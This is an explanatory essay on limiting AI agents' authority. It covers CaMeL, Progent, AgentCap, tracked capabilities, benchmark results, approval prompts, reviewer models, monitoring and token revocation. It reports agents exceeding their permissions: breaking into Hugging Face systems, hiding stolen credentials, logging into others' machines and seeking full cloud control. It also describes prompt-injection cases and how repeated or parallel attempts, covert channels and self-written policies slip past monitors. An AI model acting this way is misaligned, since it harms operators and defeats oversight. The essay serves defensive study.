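A network limit can't distinguish a legitimate email from one that leaks data, because both use the same connection and differ only in recipient and contents. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a planted instruction can still get sensitive data out in a plausible message.

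### Rules about a whole sequence

CaMeL's policies look at one tool call at a time. They can trace where its inputs came from, but they have no natural way to require that some other step happen earlier or later. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps security analysts and must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take and looks for a path that breaks a rule such as

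always (disconnect ⇒ approval already given).

If it finds one, it shows that path to the planning model, which can try to write a better plan.

In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, the extension caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The six it missed included one that disconnected a computer without approval and one that opened an incident report and never closed it. Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of the rules because CaMeL can't easily express them, so the test doesn't measure how often such cases arise. Checking a plan in advance can't establish who will have access to a shared file when the agent sends it, so CaMeL's check at the moment of the call is still necessary.

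### Progent: permissions drafted by a model

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild their agents around a planner and an interpreter. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and puts a check between it and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool for certain inputs. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. If no rule covers a call, Progent blocks it.

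A language model writes the policy from the user's request before it sees any outside text. As the agent works, the model can propose changes to the policy based on what the tools return. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to do the week's tasks listed in Alice's email.

| What the agent has just learned | Proposed change | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| the user's request | allow a search for Alice's email | starts with this policy |
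| the email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to Slack | allow reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages | asks for approval |
| the Slack name is "alice" | allow Slack messages only to "alice" | applies the change automatically |
| a planted instruction says to forward the inbox to a stranger | perhaps allow sending email | asks for approval, if the model proposes it |

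Progent needs to recognise which changes add permissions, and it doesn't leave this judgement to a model. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements hold, makes this comparison. A hijacked model can therefore propose any policy but can't widen its permissions without approval. The approver can be a person or a fixed setting that either accepts all expansions or refuses them all.

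This protects the user only if the approver can tell a legitimate expansion from a harmful one. In the example, both requests came from emails. A user who approves the first because it looks like part of the task has to notice that the second doesn't.

### AgentCap: a grant for each request

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) has the application's developer write the policy in advance. The agent then requests permission before each tool call. If the request meets the policy, AgentCap issues a signed token for that tool, resource and purpose, and a separate gateway checks the token before passing on the call. Unlike a bearer token, this token is tied to one agent and one session, so it doesn't work for anyone who copies it.

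Their banking policy shows how narrow a grant can be. To send money, an agent must have a valid token for checking the balance and name a purpose from a short list. The recipient must appear in trusted text such as the user's request, not only in a document the agent has read. The resulting token covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds.

The policy can also forbid combinations of tools. A developer might put tools that read customer records in one group and tools that send messages in another, then rule that no agent may hold tokens from both groups in one session. If a rule names three groups, AgentCap bans every pair among them, so a developer who wrote the trifecta as a single rule would leave the agent with only one of the three powers.

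A separate program checks the policy for dangerous combinations of permissions before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it examined all 28 pairs and found that the policy prohibited six and that no permitted pair joined sensitive data with outside communication. It also found two contradictory rules that prevented any agent from deleting a customer. This kind of analysis comes closest to measuring authority directly, but it covers only the powers the developer has listed.

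### Tracked capabilities: rules in the programming language

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the object-capability model to the code that an agent writes. The agent works by writing short programs in Scala 3, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. Older capability languages enforce their rules while a program is running. Scala's compiler can also record the capabilities that each function may use as part of the function's type, a description that the compiler checks automatically.

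*LACUNA* (2026) explains that a function's type includes the capabilities the function uses. For example, if a function writes text to a file f, its type includes f. A function whose type includes no capabilities can calculate a result but can't write a file, send a message or affect anything else outside itself. The compiler rejects a function that uses a capability its type doesn't include.

Odersky and colleagues use this to protect secrets. Suppose an agent has to compare confidential contracts and summarise the changes. The agent's code receives the contracts in a wrapper and can work on the contents only by passing the wrapper a function that uses no capabilities. The compiler accepts a function that counts the words but rejects one that saves them to a public file. The word count comes back in a wrapper too. If the agent prints it, the user sees the number but the agent sees only asterisks.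 To write the summary, the code passes the wrapped text to a separate, trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary.

An ordinary sandbox would miss a leak in this example because the agent is allowed both to read the contracts and to contact the cloud service that runs its model. Each action stays within the sandbox's limits, but the harm comes from sending the contents of the contracts to the service.

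Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL has a gap because a value loses its labels once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. Their own agent avoids this problem because it never receives the secret as text. Their design doesn't prevent hidden signals, however. A program could reveal that a secret contains a certain word by taking longer to finish, which is one of Lampson's covert channels.

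### Results on AgentDojo

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an assistant with access to a bank account, Slack, travel bookings and an office workspace with email, calendars and files. A recent version has 97 user tasks and 949 attacks. Each attack pairs a user task with a harmful instruction planted in data that the agent reads. A useful defence should stop the attacks and still let the agent complete its tasks.

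| System and date | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, November 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% without it, none with it | 75.7% without it, 75.0% with it, under attack |
| AgentCap, November 2026 | GPT-4o | 45.6% without it, 5.1% with it | 73.6% without it, 74.9% with it, under attack |
| CaMeL, September 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 51%, with no attacks |
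| Tracked capabilities, March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 40–64%, depending on the area |
| Tracked capabilities, March 2026 | o4-mini | one | 48–69%, depending on the area |
| Progent, earlier result (2025) | GPT-4o | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it | about the same with and without it |
| CaMeL, earlier result (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 1–54%, depending on the area |
| CaMeL, earlier result (2025) | o4-mini | one | 63–81%, depending on the area |

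AgentCap stopped every attack on GPT-5.4. When there were no attacks, the agent's task completion rate was 7.2 percentage points lower with AgentCap than without it, because the policy refused some legitimate calls. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao traced the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o to three causes. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which AgentCap doesn't check. Others used an input that the policy didn't protect, or an untrusted source that the developer had forgotten to label. Each check added less than 0.2 milliseconds. The results come from a single run of each test, so small differences may be due to chance.

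On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, AgentCap again stopped all the attacks on GPT-5.4. Without it, 12.0% of the attacks had succeeded. Task completion under attack fell more than on the first benchmark, from 73.0% to 65.4%.

The newest CaMeL figures come from Nikolaou and colleagues, who compared it with their extension on 97 tasks without attacks. CaMeL completed 49. Policies in both systems blocked another 17, and 22 failed under both because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A better planning model would probably help with the 22 but not the 17, which the policies would still block. CaMeL may also waste work, since it can run most of a long plan before a policy blocks the last step.

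Odersky and colleagues tested tracked capabilities with the same two models as CaMeL's original evaluation. They describe the two systems' task completion rates as comparable, but the rates differ widely in some areas. On office tasks with o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81% and tracked capabilities 53%. On travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed 1% and tracked capabilities 64%. It is also debatable whether the one successful attack against tracked capabilities should count as a success. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review that recommended another, and AgentDojo counts any mention of the other hotel as a success for the attacker.

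In the main safety test, agents received a project with a folder of secrets. Each model went through 131 trials, which included planted instructions and users who asked for the secrets outright or pretended to be administrators. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked anything. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Sonnet completed 99% of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83% without it, while MiniMax completed 90% with it and 88% without.

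Writing Scala instead of calling tools directly made little difference to how well agents worked. Three models improved by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points on simulated customer service, and MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7% on a set of coding tasks. Checking a program usually took less than a second. In the customer-service tests, models had to correct and resubmit at most 8% of their programs.

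Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% figure given earlier for Progent with an approver that accepted every proposed policy expansion, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider. Unlike AgentCap and tracked capabilities, Progent needs extra model calls to write and update its policies.

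### Why the figures are hard to compare

Two evaluations of Progent on GPT-4o disagree. Shi and colleagues reported that it let through 1.0% of attacks, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that it let through more than AgentCap, which let through 5.1%. One likely reason is that Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that they considered outside Progent's purpose. These attacks steer the agent towards one legitimate hotel over another. Each applies to 20 user tasks, so together they make up 40 of the 949 cases, enough to add about four percentage points.

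The new comparison may also favour AgentCap. Its developers wrote its policies after reading descriptions of all the benchmark's user tasks, though before running the tests, whereas Progent's model had to write a policy for each request as it arrived. With GPT-4o and no attacks, AgentCap completed 78% of the tasks and Progent 68%, partly because Progent's policies blocked inputs its model hadn't predicted. The gap might be smaller for a company whose users make unexpected requests.

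Results also depend heavily on the choice of model and attack. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a common attack, which never succeeded, even without a defence. The models made seven tool calls that the attacker wanted, and a simple list of approved payees blocked them. If no attacks succeed against the undefended models, this test can't show whether one defence is better than another. But it used only 20 attacks per condition, and GPT-5.4 failed a third of the time in AgentCap's larger test.

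### Who writes the policy

A person has to write the rules for AgentCap and CaMeL, while Progent can have a model derive them from the request. Using a model saves a lot of work and can produce a narrower policy, because a single policy for all tasks has to allow whatever any of them might need. It works best when the request is specific. With GPT-4o, the initial policy alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%.

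This is harder when the request is vague. Someone who asks an agent to "do what Alice's email says" hasn't specified what the agent may do, so most of the permissions have to come from the email. Progent then depends on its approver. If the approver refuses every expansion of permissions, the agent can't finish the task, and if it accepts every one, a planted instruction can get through. Zhang proposes that whoever runs the agent can also set a ceiling on its permissions for the task. A person's approval can't take the agent above that ceiling or replace a permission it doesn't have. Somebody still has to choose a ceiling high enough for the parts of the task that nobody foresaw.

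The model that writes the policy can also make mistakes. Shi and colleagues tried several models in this role, and fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded with each. On another benchmark, ASB, 3.9% of attacks succeeded, mostly because the harmful tools had names and descriptions similar to those of the tools the task needed. Rules that people wrote with extra knowledge of the tools stopped all the attacks. When Shi and colleagues planted instructions for the model to widen its own policy and automatically approved every change, attacks succeeded only slightly more often.

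Suppose a developer tells the invented coding agent to "fix the billing bug and get it out today". A model could reasonably conclude that the agent needs to merge its change into the billing repository. If that repository deploys automatically, permission to merge gives the agent authority over one production service. If the model carelessly allows merges into any repository, the agent keeps its authority over all 12 services. A developer's fixed rule against merging would prevent both outcomes, but the agent then couldn't do what the user asked.

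Nikolaou and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a request from an analyst who was short of time and wanted to skip the approval before disconnecting a computer, and the resulting plan skipped it. CaMeL allowed the plan because its policies had no rule about approval. The extension blocked it because someone had written that rule beforehand. A policy derived only from the analyst's request would presumably have allowed the plan too.

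None of these methods prevents harm that an agent can do with correctly granted permissions. For example, an agent with permission to write to the billing branch can put a harmful change there. If the agent may choose a hotel, an attacker can persuade it to choose the attacker's. Shi and colleagues state explicitly that Progent cannot prevent this kind of harm.

### Outside attackers and the model's own aims

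Most of this work is designed to protect a well-meaning agent and its user from untrusted text written by third parties. Whether the same limits would hold against a model pursuing its own goals depends on what the model controls.

| System | Whom it is designed to stop | What a model with its own aim could still influence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | outsiders who plant text | the plan, and the values it writes into the plan |
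| Progent | outsiders who plant text | the policy, if the same model writes it |
| AgentCap | outsiders who control what the agent reads | the purpose it states for each call |
| Tracked capabilities | outsiders, hostile users and the model itself | anything its capabilities allow, and hidden signals |

CaMeL assumes that the planning model is trying to carry out the user's request. In Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, any value the planner writes directly into the program counts as trusted. In the email example, a planner with its own aim could write in an address of its choice, and the extension's recipient check would accept it. The label that lists permitted readers would still stop the planner from sending private notes to that address.

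Progent's rules constrain the agent regardless of its aims, as long as something else wrote them. But in Shi and colleagues' main tests, GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote its own policy. A model with its own aim could give itself broad permissions in the initial policy, which by default needs no approval. A company could reduce this risk by having a different model write the policy, having a person review it, or adding fixed rules that the model can't override.

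AgentCap doesn't rely on the model to enforce anything, so the developer's rules apply even if the agent is hostile. The agent's stated purpose adds little protection in that case, because an agent trying to send money can choose "pay bill" from the list of purposes.

Only Odersky and colleagues explicitly treat the model as a possible attacker, including a model that fully cooperates with an outsider. Their guarantee is strongest for protecting secrets. If the model has permission to write to a file, the compiler won't stop it from writing something harmful there.

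### The invented agent and the shell

Progent or AgentCap could use a rule on tool inputs to let the invented agent read all 40 repositories but write only to the assigned branch. This would limit the agent's authority as much as a credential proxy with a branch rule does.

The proxy still lets the agent copy private code from the other 39 repositories into its own branch. CaMeL and tracked capabilities could also prevent this, using labels or wrappers on that code. They would be less help in judging the repair itself. A repair depends on the code that the agent has read, so a rule against using anything derived from other people's text would block every repair. The company would have to let the text through and control only where it goes.

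These systems constrain an agent only when it acts through the tools they check. Coding agents usually have a shell, and a rule that allows "run a command" permits whatever the command can do. Shi and colleagues warn that the version of Progent that runs as a proxy can't control tools built into the agent. Odersky and colleagues say that outside programs escape the compiler's checks, and they recommend adding a sandbox. If the invented agent's original token were still in its virtual machine, the agent could use a shell command to send the token straight to the code host and regain all its original authority, whatever the rules for its other tools.

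## Approval, review and monitoring of powers the AI keeps

An agent may need a dangerous power to do its job. Suppose the company in the invented example wants its coding agent to release repairs as well as write them. The faulty program could be any of the 12 that deploy automatically, so the agent must be able to merge changes into all 12 repositories, and a token for one branch would not be enough. The company can still supervise how the agent uses this power by asking a person to approve each merge, having another model review it, or watching the logs and responding if something looks wrong.

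Supervision leaves the power in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, lists safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Under "system oversight", people and AI systems detect harmful actions and prevent them. Under "system architecture", the model can't cause the harm because it lacks the necessary permissions or output channels. Only the architecture limits authority. (OpenAI has since begun rewriting the policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).)

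Some kinds of supervision can stop an action, while others only report it.

| Mechanism | When it examines an action | Can it stop that action? | Does it remove the power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | before the action | yes, if the person refuses | no |
| Reviewer model | before the action | yes, if the model refuses | no |
| Monitoring of logs | usually afterwards | no, but someone who responds can stop later ones | no |
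| Token without the permission | the service checks every request | yes, always | yes |

### Approval prompts

With an approval prompt, the harness holds back a tool call, shows it to the user and waits for an answer. Users can set Codex to ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave its sandbox, or never ask. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The second option lets the agent take that type of action unsupervised until the session ends.

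Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. The high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. They may reject many plans because of taste rather than safety, but they evidently read them.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

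The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that approval prompts work badly, because its customers get more done without them. Still, the commands were obviously dangerous, and the testers knew they were being evaluated. I put more weight on the decline over a session than on the exact 13.6%.

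Permission prompts also lead people to switch off protection. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any code in a particular programming language, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similar rules among OpenAI's staff.

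Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic sees this as a natural change in how people supervise, but warns that this supervision works only if the user is skilled and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes wrong.

Approval requests may be more effective when there are fewer of them. Singapore's guidance, as summarised in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), reserves approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. For the release agent, this could mean one approval request for each merge and none for the hundreds of commands before it.

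### Reviewer models

In Codex, a separate reviewer model answers approval requests in the user's place. The main agent works inside its sandbox and asks when it needs to do something outside it. The reviewer then reads a shortened record of the session and the exact request, and approves or refuses it. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the manual page for this feature, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same.

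Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have prompted a person for approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Claude Code's auto mode works similarly but covers more actions, including most shell commands. Reading files and editing the project don't need review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast check that errs towards blocking and a slower one that rechecks whatever the first flags. The slower check cuts the share of actions wrongly blocked in ordinary traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions.

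OpenAI's reviewer sees tool outputs and the agent's messages to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that neither the agent's explanations nor text planted in a web page can sway it. But it can't always tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of the job the agent wants to cancel.

| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped |
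|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases where Claude went beyond the user's wishes | Anthropic's | 83% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Anthropic's | 94.3% |
| the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Anthropic's | 89% |
| invented cases where Codex goes beyond the user's wishes | OpenAI's | 90.3% |
| invented cases of planted instructions | OpenAI's | 99.3% |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better. The first test is the most realistic but covers so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The last figure leaves out planted instructions to delete or tamper with data, and including them lowers it to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer misses these mainly because it rates them as not serious enough to block.

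In the tester study, the model did far better than people. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

Auto mode's reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, called "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside service. But a model still has to recognise that an action is a hard deny. If the sandbox held no secrets, the agent couldn't leak any, even if the reviewer made a mistake.

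Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewer provides no guarantees and shouldn't count as protection against a model that hides its aims. The reviewer never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

### Monitoring after the fact

Reviewing an action delays it, so a company may prefer to let actions run and check the records for trouble afterward. Someone then has to notice an alert and respond. In July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days after its agents had finished breaking into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

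OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That would be much faster than in July, but the invented agent could merge harmful changes into all 12 repositories in a few minutes. The alert might prevent further harmful changes, and it would help the company undo those already merged.

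Anthropic notes that if a planted instruction makes an agent send out data through a service it normally uses, the log contains only a successful, authorised request, so a reviewer would find nothing suspicious. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before the model reads them, even though this takes time.

OpenAI tested another monitoring system by replaying a few internal deployments in which a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model logged in to several of its user's running machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to log in to other employees' machines. OpenAI doesn't say why those attempts failed, but if the model's account lacked permission to access the machines, that restriction blocked the logins even though the monitor didn't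 catch them.

### OpenAI's retrospective test of its reviewer

OpenAI's reviewer model wasn't running during the July incident because the company's research tests lacked many of the safeguards in its products. Afterwards, OpenAI gave the reviewer records of what the agents had done. OpenAI reports that in these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

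This is a good reason to use such a reviewer in research too, but not as a replacement for the missing limits. Flagging most dangerous actions still leaves some unflagged, and OpenAI hasn't published the share. The test also couldn't show whether each agent would have stopped after a refusal or tried something else.

The result also depends on which actions reach the reviewer. In Codex, the reviewer examines only requests to go beyond existing limits. The research agents' message board used access the agents already had, so a reviewer set up as in Codex might never have received the requests involved, although it could have seen later ones.

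OpenAI also found that giving the models the instructions and harness from its Codex product could cut their tendency to break into infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. However, an agent that still misbehaved would have had the same powers as before.

### AI control

AI control is a field of safety research that plans for a model that may be working against its operators. Its researchers don't assume that training has given the model good aims, and ask whether monitoring, review and limited access would still prevent serious harm. The *Singapore Consensus* includes methods in which people and more trusted, weaker models watch over a more capable one, but warns that nobody has verified the aims of the monitoring models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layering several safeguards because each has weaknesses. Limited access reduces the model's authority,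 while monitoring and review supervise whatever authority remains. A reviewer can also help protect a limit, for example by refusing an agent's request for broader permissions.

### Five hundred attempts

A monitor that stops 99% of harmful attempts sounds excellent. But if an agent makes 500 attempts, and the monitor's chance of missing each one is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

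1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

On average, five would succeed.

The calculation assumes that the agent can keep trying. But Claude Code returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex interrupts the agent after three in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The table shows how much each rule helps on its own, still treating the attempts as independent. The right-hand column uses the 89% that auto mode achieved in the tester study.

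| When the run ends | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds, if the monitor stops 99% | The same, if it stops 89% |
|---|---|---|
| after all 500 attempts | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| at the 20th refusal | 18.2% | 90.3% |
| at the third refusal in a row | 3.0% | 29.5% |
| at the first refusal | 1.0% | 11.0% |

If the first refusal ends the run, the agent can succeed only if the monitor misses its first attempt. The chance of any success falls to 1%, and the average number of successes falls from five to about 0.01. But false alarms also end runs. In the internal snapshot from OpenAI, four of the seven refusals led the agent to a safer route, and this rule would have ended the work each time.

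The rule is also much less effective when many agents run at once, because stopping one doesn't stop the rest. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If 700 separate runs each ended at the first refusal, and each had a 1% chance of succeeding before that, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%. If the successful agent shared a working credential, as OpenAI's agents did, the others could use it too. To prevent this, a detection in one run would have to stop every related run.

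Attempts may not be independent. In the extreme case, the 500 attempts are so alike that the monitor catches all of them or none. There is then a 99% chance that none succeeds and a 1% chance that all do, so the average number of successes is still five. Ending the run at the first refusal no longer helps, because if the monitor misses one attempt, it misses them all.

Real monitors probably fall somewhere in between. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. An action that resembles something the user once approved could therefore get through repeatedly, even if it exploits no weakness.

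A second reviewer doesn't necessarily fix this. Two reviewers who each miss 1% of attempts would together miss 0.01% if their errors were independent, but still 1% if they always made the same mistakes. The tester study allows a rough check of whether people's errors are independent of the model's. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those. If their judgement had been independent of the model's, they would have refused about 16. Adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

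None of this arithmetic is necessary if the AI lacks the power. An agent whose access token can't merge changes will fail every time, however many attempts it makes and whether or not they are alike. This assumes that the code host enforces the limit and that the agent has no other way to get the change merged, such as a key it has found or a colleague who does what it asks.

### Why companies leave the power in place

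The strongest reason is that many useful tasks require an agent to take a dangerous action correctly. An agent that restarts a broken service has to be able to stop it, and one that releases software has to be able to change what customers use. The *International AI Safety Report* describes sandboxing as a way to prevent harm from autonomous agents, but notes that it isn't always possible when the AI has to act directly in the world.

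A reviewer that handles exceptions to a sandbox's limits may also help keep those limits in place, because some people will turn off a sandbox that constantly interrupts them. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this happened with Codex, where users who were tired of prompts switched to a mode without any enforced restrictions.

Even so, an agent often has more power than its task needs. Anthropic describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a role with full control over the whole cloud account, and auto mode blocked it. The task required only the power to grant one read-only role. If Claude's account had been limited to that, the mistake would have been harmless even without auto mode's review.

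In another case, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 running containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The task may well have required stopping some processes, so the company couldn't simply remove that power. It could have limited Claude to its user's jobs and left the reviewer to judge the rest.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The recommendation is consistent with that result if people review a few important changes carefully instead of clicking through hundreds of routine ones. However, the *International AI Safety Report* warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much, and that some decisions happen too fast for people to take part.

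### When joint approval limits an agent

Requiring approval reduces what an agent can do alone if the agent can't complete the action without somebody else's agreement. The system that enforces the requirement has to check for that agreement, and the agent must not be able to supply it. Each approval should also cover one exact action, so that the agent can't, for example, change code after someone has approved it.

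GitHub can be set to withhold a deployment credential until a designated reviewer approves, which meets the first requirement. How much this limits the hypothetical agent depends on the rest of the setup.

| Arrangement | Production services the agent can change alone | Production services it can change with the approver's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| no approval | 12 | 12 |
| the harness asks before using its merge tool, but the agent's shell can also use the token | 12 | 12 |
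| another person must approve each deployment | none | 12 |
| the agent can also use the approver's account | 12 | 12 |

In the third arrangement, the agent can no longer deploy by itself, even if it tries 500 times overnight while nobody is there to approve. But the cautious bound on its authority is still 12, because the approver might agree to anything. Whether a lower figure is justified depends on how well the approver reads the changes, as it did with the gatekeeper of a boxed AI.

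Joint approval is most useful when approvers see few requests and can understand them. If an approver can carefully review five deployments a day, the company could cap the agent at five. The agent could then change at most five production services a day, even if the approver made a mistake every time.

A person and a model can also share the decision. When OpenAI's reviewer refuses an action in Codex, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. OpenAI says the retry still goes to the reviewer, which considers the user's approval but can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Neither the agent nor a tired user can authorise those actions alone. The user may still be able to change the settings or run the command by hand, so a company that wants to restrict its users too has to enforce the rule somewhere they don't control.

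## Expiry, revocation and shutdown

When a monitor raises an alert, the usual response is to stop the agent. At the company in the invented example, an engineer deletes the virtual machine and the agent stops running. But the code host still accepts the agent's token from anyone who has a copy, and the production servers still run whatever the agent deployed to them.

| What the agent may leave behind | Why it still works | What ends it |
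|---|---|---|
| a copy of its token | the code host checks only the token | the token expires, or the code host cancels it |
| an account at an outside service | whoever has the password can log in | the service closes the account |
| a scheduled job in a repository | the code host runs the job on its own machines | someone finds and deletes the job |
| a harmful program in production | the servers have their own copy | someone restores the earlier version |
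| a token passed to a helper agent | the helper runs in another sandbox | the token expires, or the code host cancels it |

In UK AISI's tests, later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and OpenAI's agents kept stolen credentials in an outside storage account.

A company can also withdraw an agent's authority without stopping it. If the code host cancels the token, the agent can keep editing files in its virtual machine, but it can no longer change a repository unless it has another means of access.

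### Expiry and revocation lists

A short-lived token includes an expiry time, after which the service refuses it. This works even if nobody has noticed a problem or knows who has copies.

Long tasks need a series of short-lived tokens. If the agent can renew them itself, an attacker can copy the credential it uses, and the short lifetime achieves little. A program outside the sandbox should therefore renew the tokens and stop issuing them when the run ends. Very short lifetimes are practical if a program issues a token for each action, as AgentCap does with payment tokens that last 30 seconds.

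Revocation cancels a token before it expires, which requires someone to know which token to cancel. If a service looks up every token in its own database, it can delete the entry and refuse the next request. Other services accept signed tokens, which they can check without contacting the issuer. The issuer then has to publish a revocation list of cancelled tokens, and each service has to consult it. A service with an old copy of the list will accept a cancelled token. If a service can't get the list, it must either refuse everyone or risk accepting a cancelled token.

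Cancelling a macaroon's identifier also disables every narrower version that agents have passed down a chain.

### The caretaker and the irrevocability objection

Critics of capability systems have long argued that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues quote Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who wrote in 2001 that such systems make delegation trivial and "revocation is infeasible". The argument's premises are that once a program holds a reference, no other program can remove it, not even the one that created the resource, and that the reference alone is enough to use the resource.

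Miller and colleagues accept both premises but reject the conclusion. They point to a method that David Redell described in 1974, which Miller and Shapiro call the caretaker pattern. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol for a while:

1. Alice creates two linked objects, a caretaker and a revoker. Both can use a shared variable that contains a reference to Carol.
2. She gives Bob the caretaker and keeps the revoker.
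3. When Bob sends the caretaker a message, it forwards the message to Carol.
4. When Alice wants to end his access, she tells the revoker to empty the variable.

Bob still has his reference to the caretaker, but the caretaker can no longer reach Carol. If he has passed his reference to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment, and Alice doesn't need to know that Ted exists. The extra step through the caretaker could slow a system down, so the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS save the result of following such chains of references.

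In Miller and Shapiro's terms, Bob loses authority over Carol, but Alice has revoked no permission. Bob never had permission to use Carol directly, and he keeps his permission to use the caretaker. Miller and Shapiro know of no critic who found a flaw in Redell's reasoning.

The method has limits. Carol must not reply to Bob with a direct reference to herself, which he could keep using after Alice revokes his access. A membrane would prevent this because it also wraps the references in replies. Alice must also set up the caretaker before she grants access, and she can't use it to remove rights that Bob already had. Miller and Shapiro suggest that if her rules require Bob to lack some right, she make that a condition of entry, like asking visitors to leave their phones at the door. Starting an agent in a fresh virtual machine with no saved logins works similarly.

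Like Boebert's objection, this one is correct about capabilities that anyone can copy, such as bearer tokens. Whoever hands over a bearer token can't disable the copy and has to either wait for it to expire or ask the service to refuse it. But a credential proxy can act as a caretaker for the token, letting the company switch off one agent's session while the real token stays valid for other uses.

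### One hour against five minutes

Suppose that at noon the company gives its agent a one-hour token that lets it merge changes into the 12 repositories that deploy automatically. A planted instruction takes over the agent, which merges one harmful change a minute, each into a different repository, starting at 12:01. The agent also saves a copy of the token where an accomplice can collect it. At 12:05, just after the fifth merge, the company deletes the virtual machine. If the accomplice has a working token, they continue merging harmful changes at the same pace.

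| Arrangement | When the access ends | Production services changed |
|---|---|---|
| one-hour token, with no way to cancel it | 13:00 | 12, the last at 12:12 |
| one-hour token, cancelled at 12:05 on a list that the code host reloads every ten minutes | between 12:05 and 12:15 | 5 to 12 |
| forwarder that holds the token, switched off at 12:05 | 12:05 | 5 |

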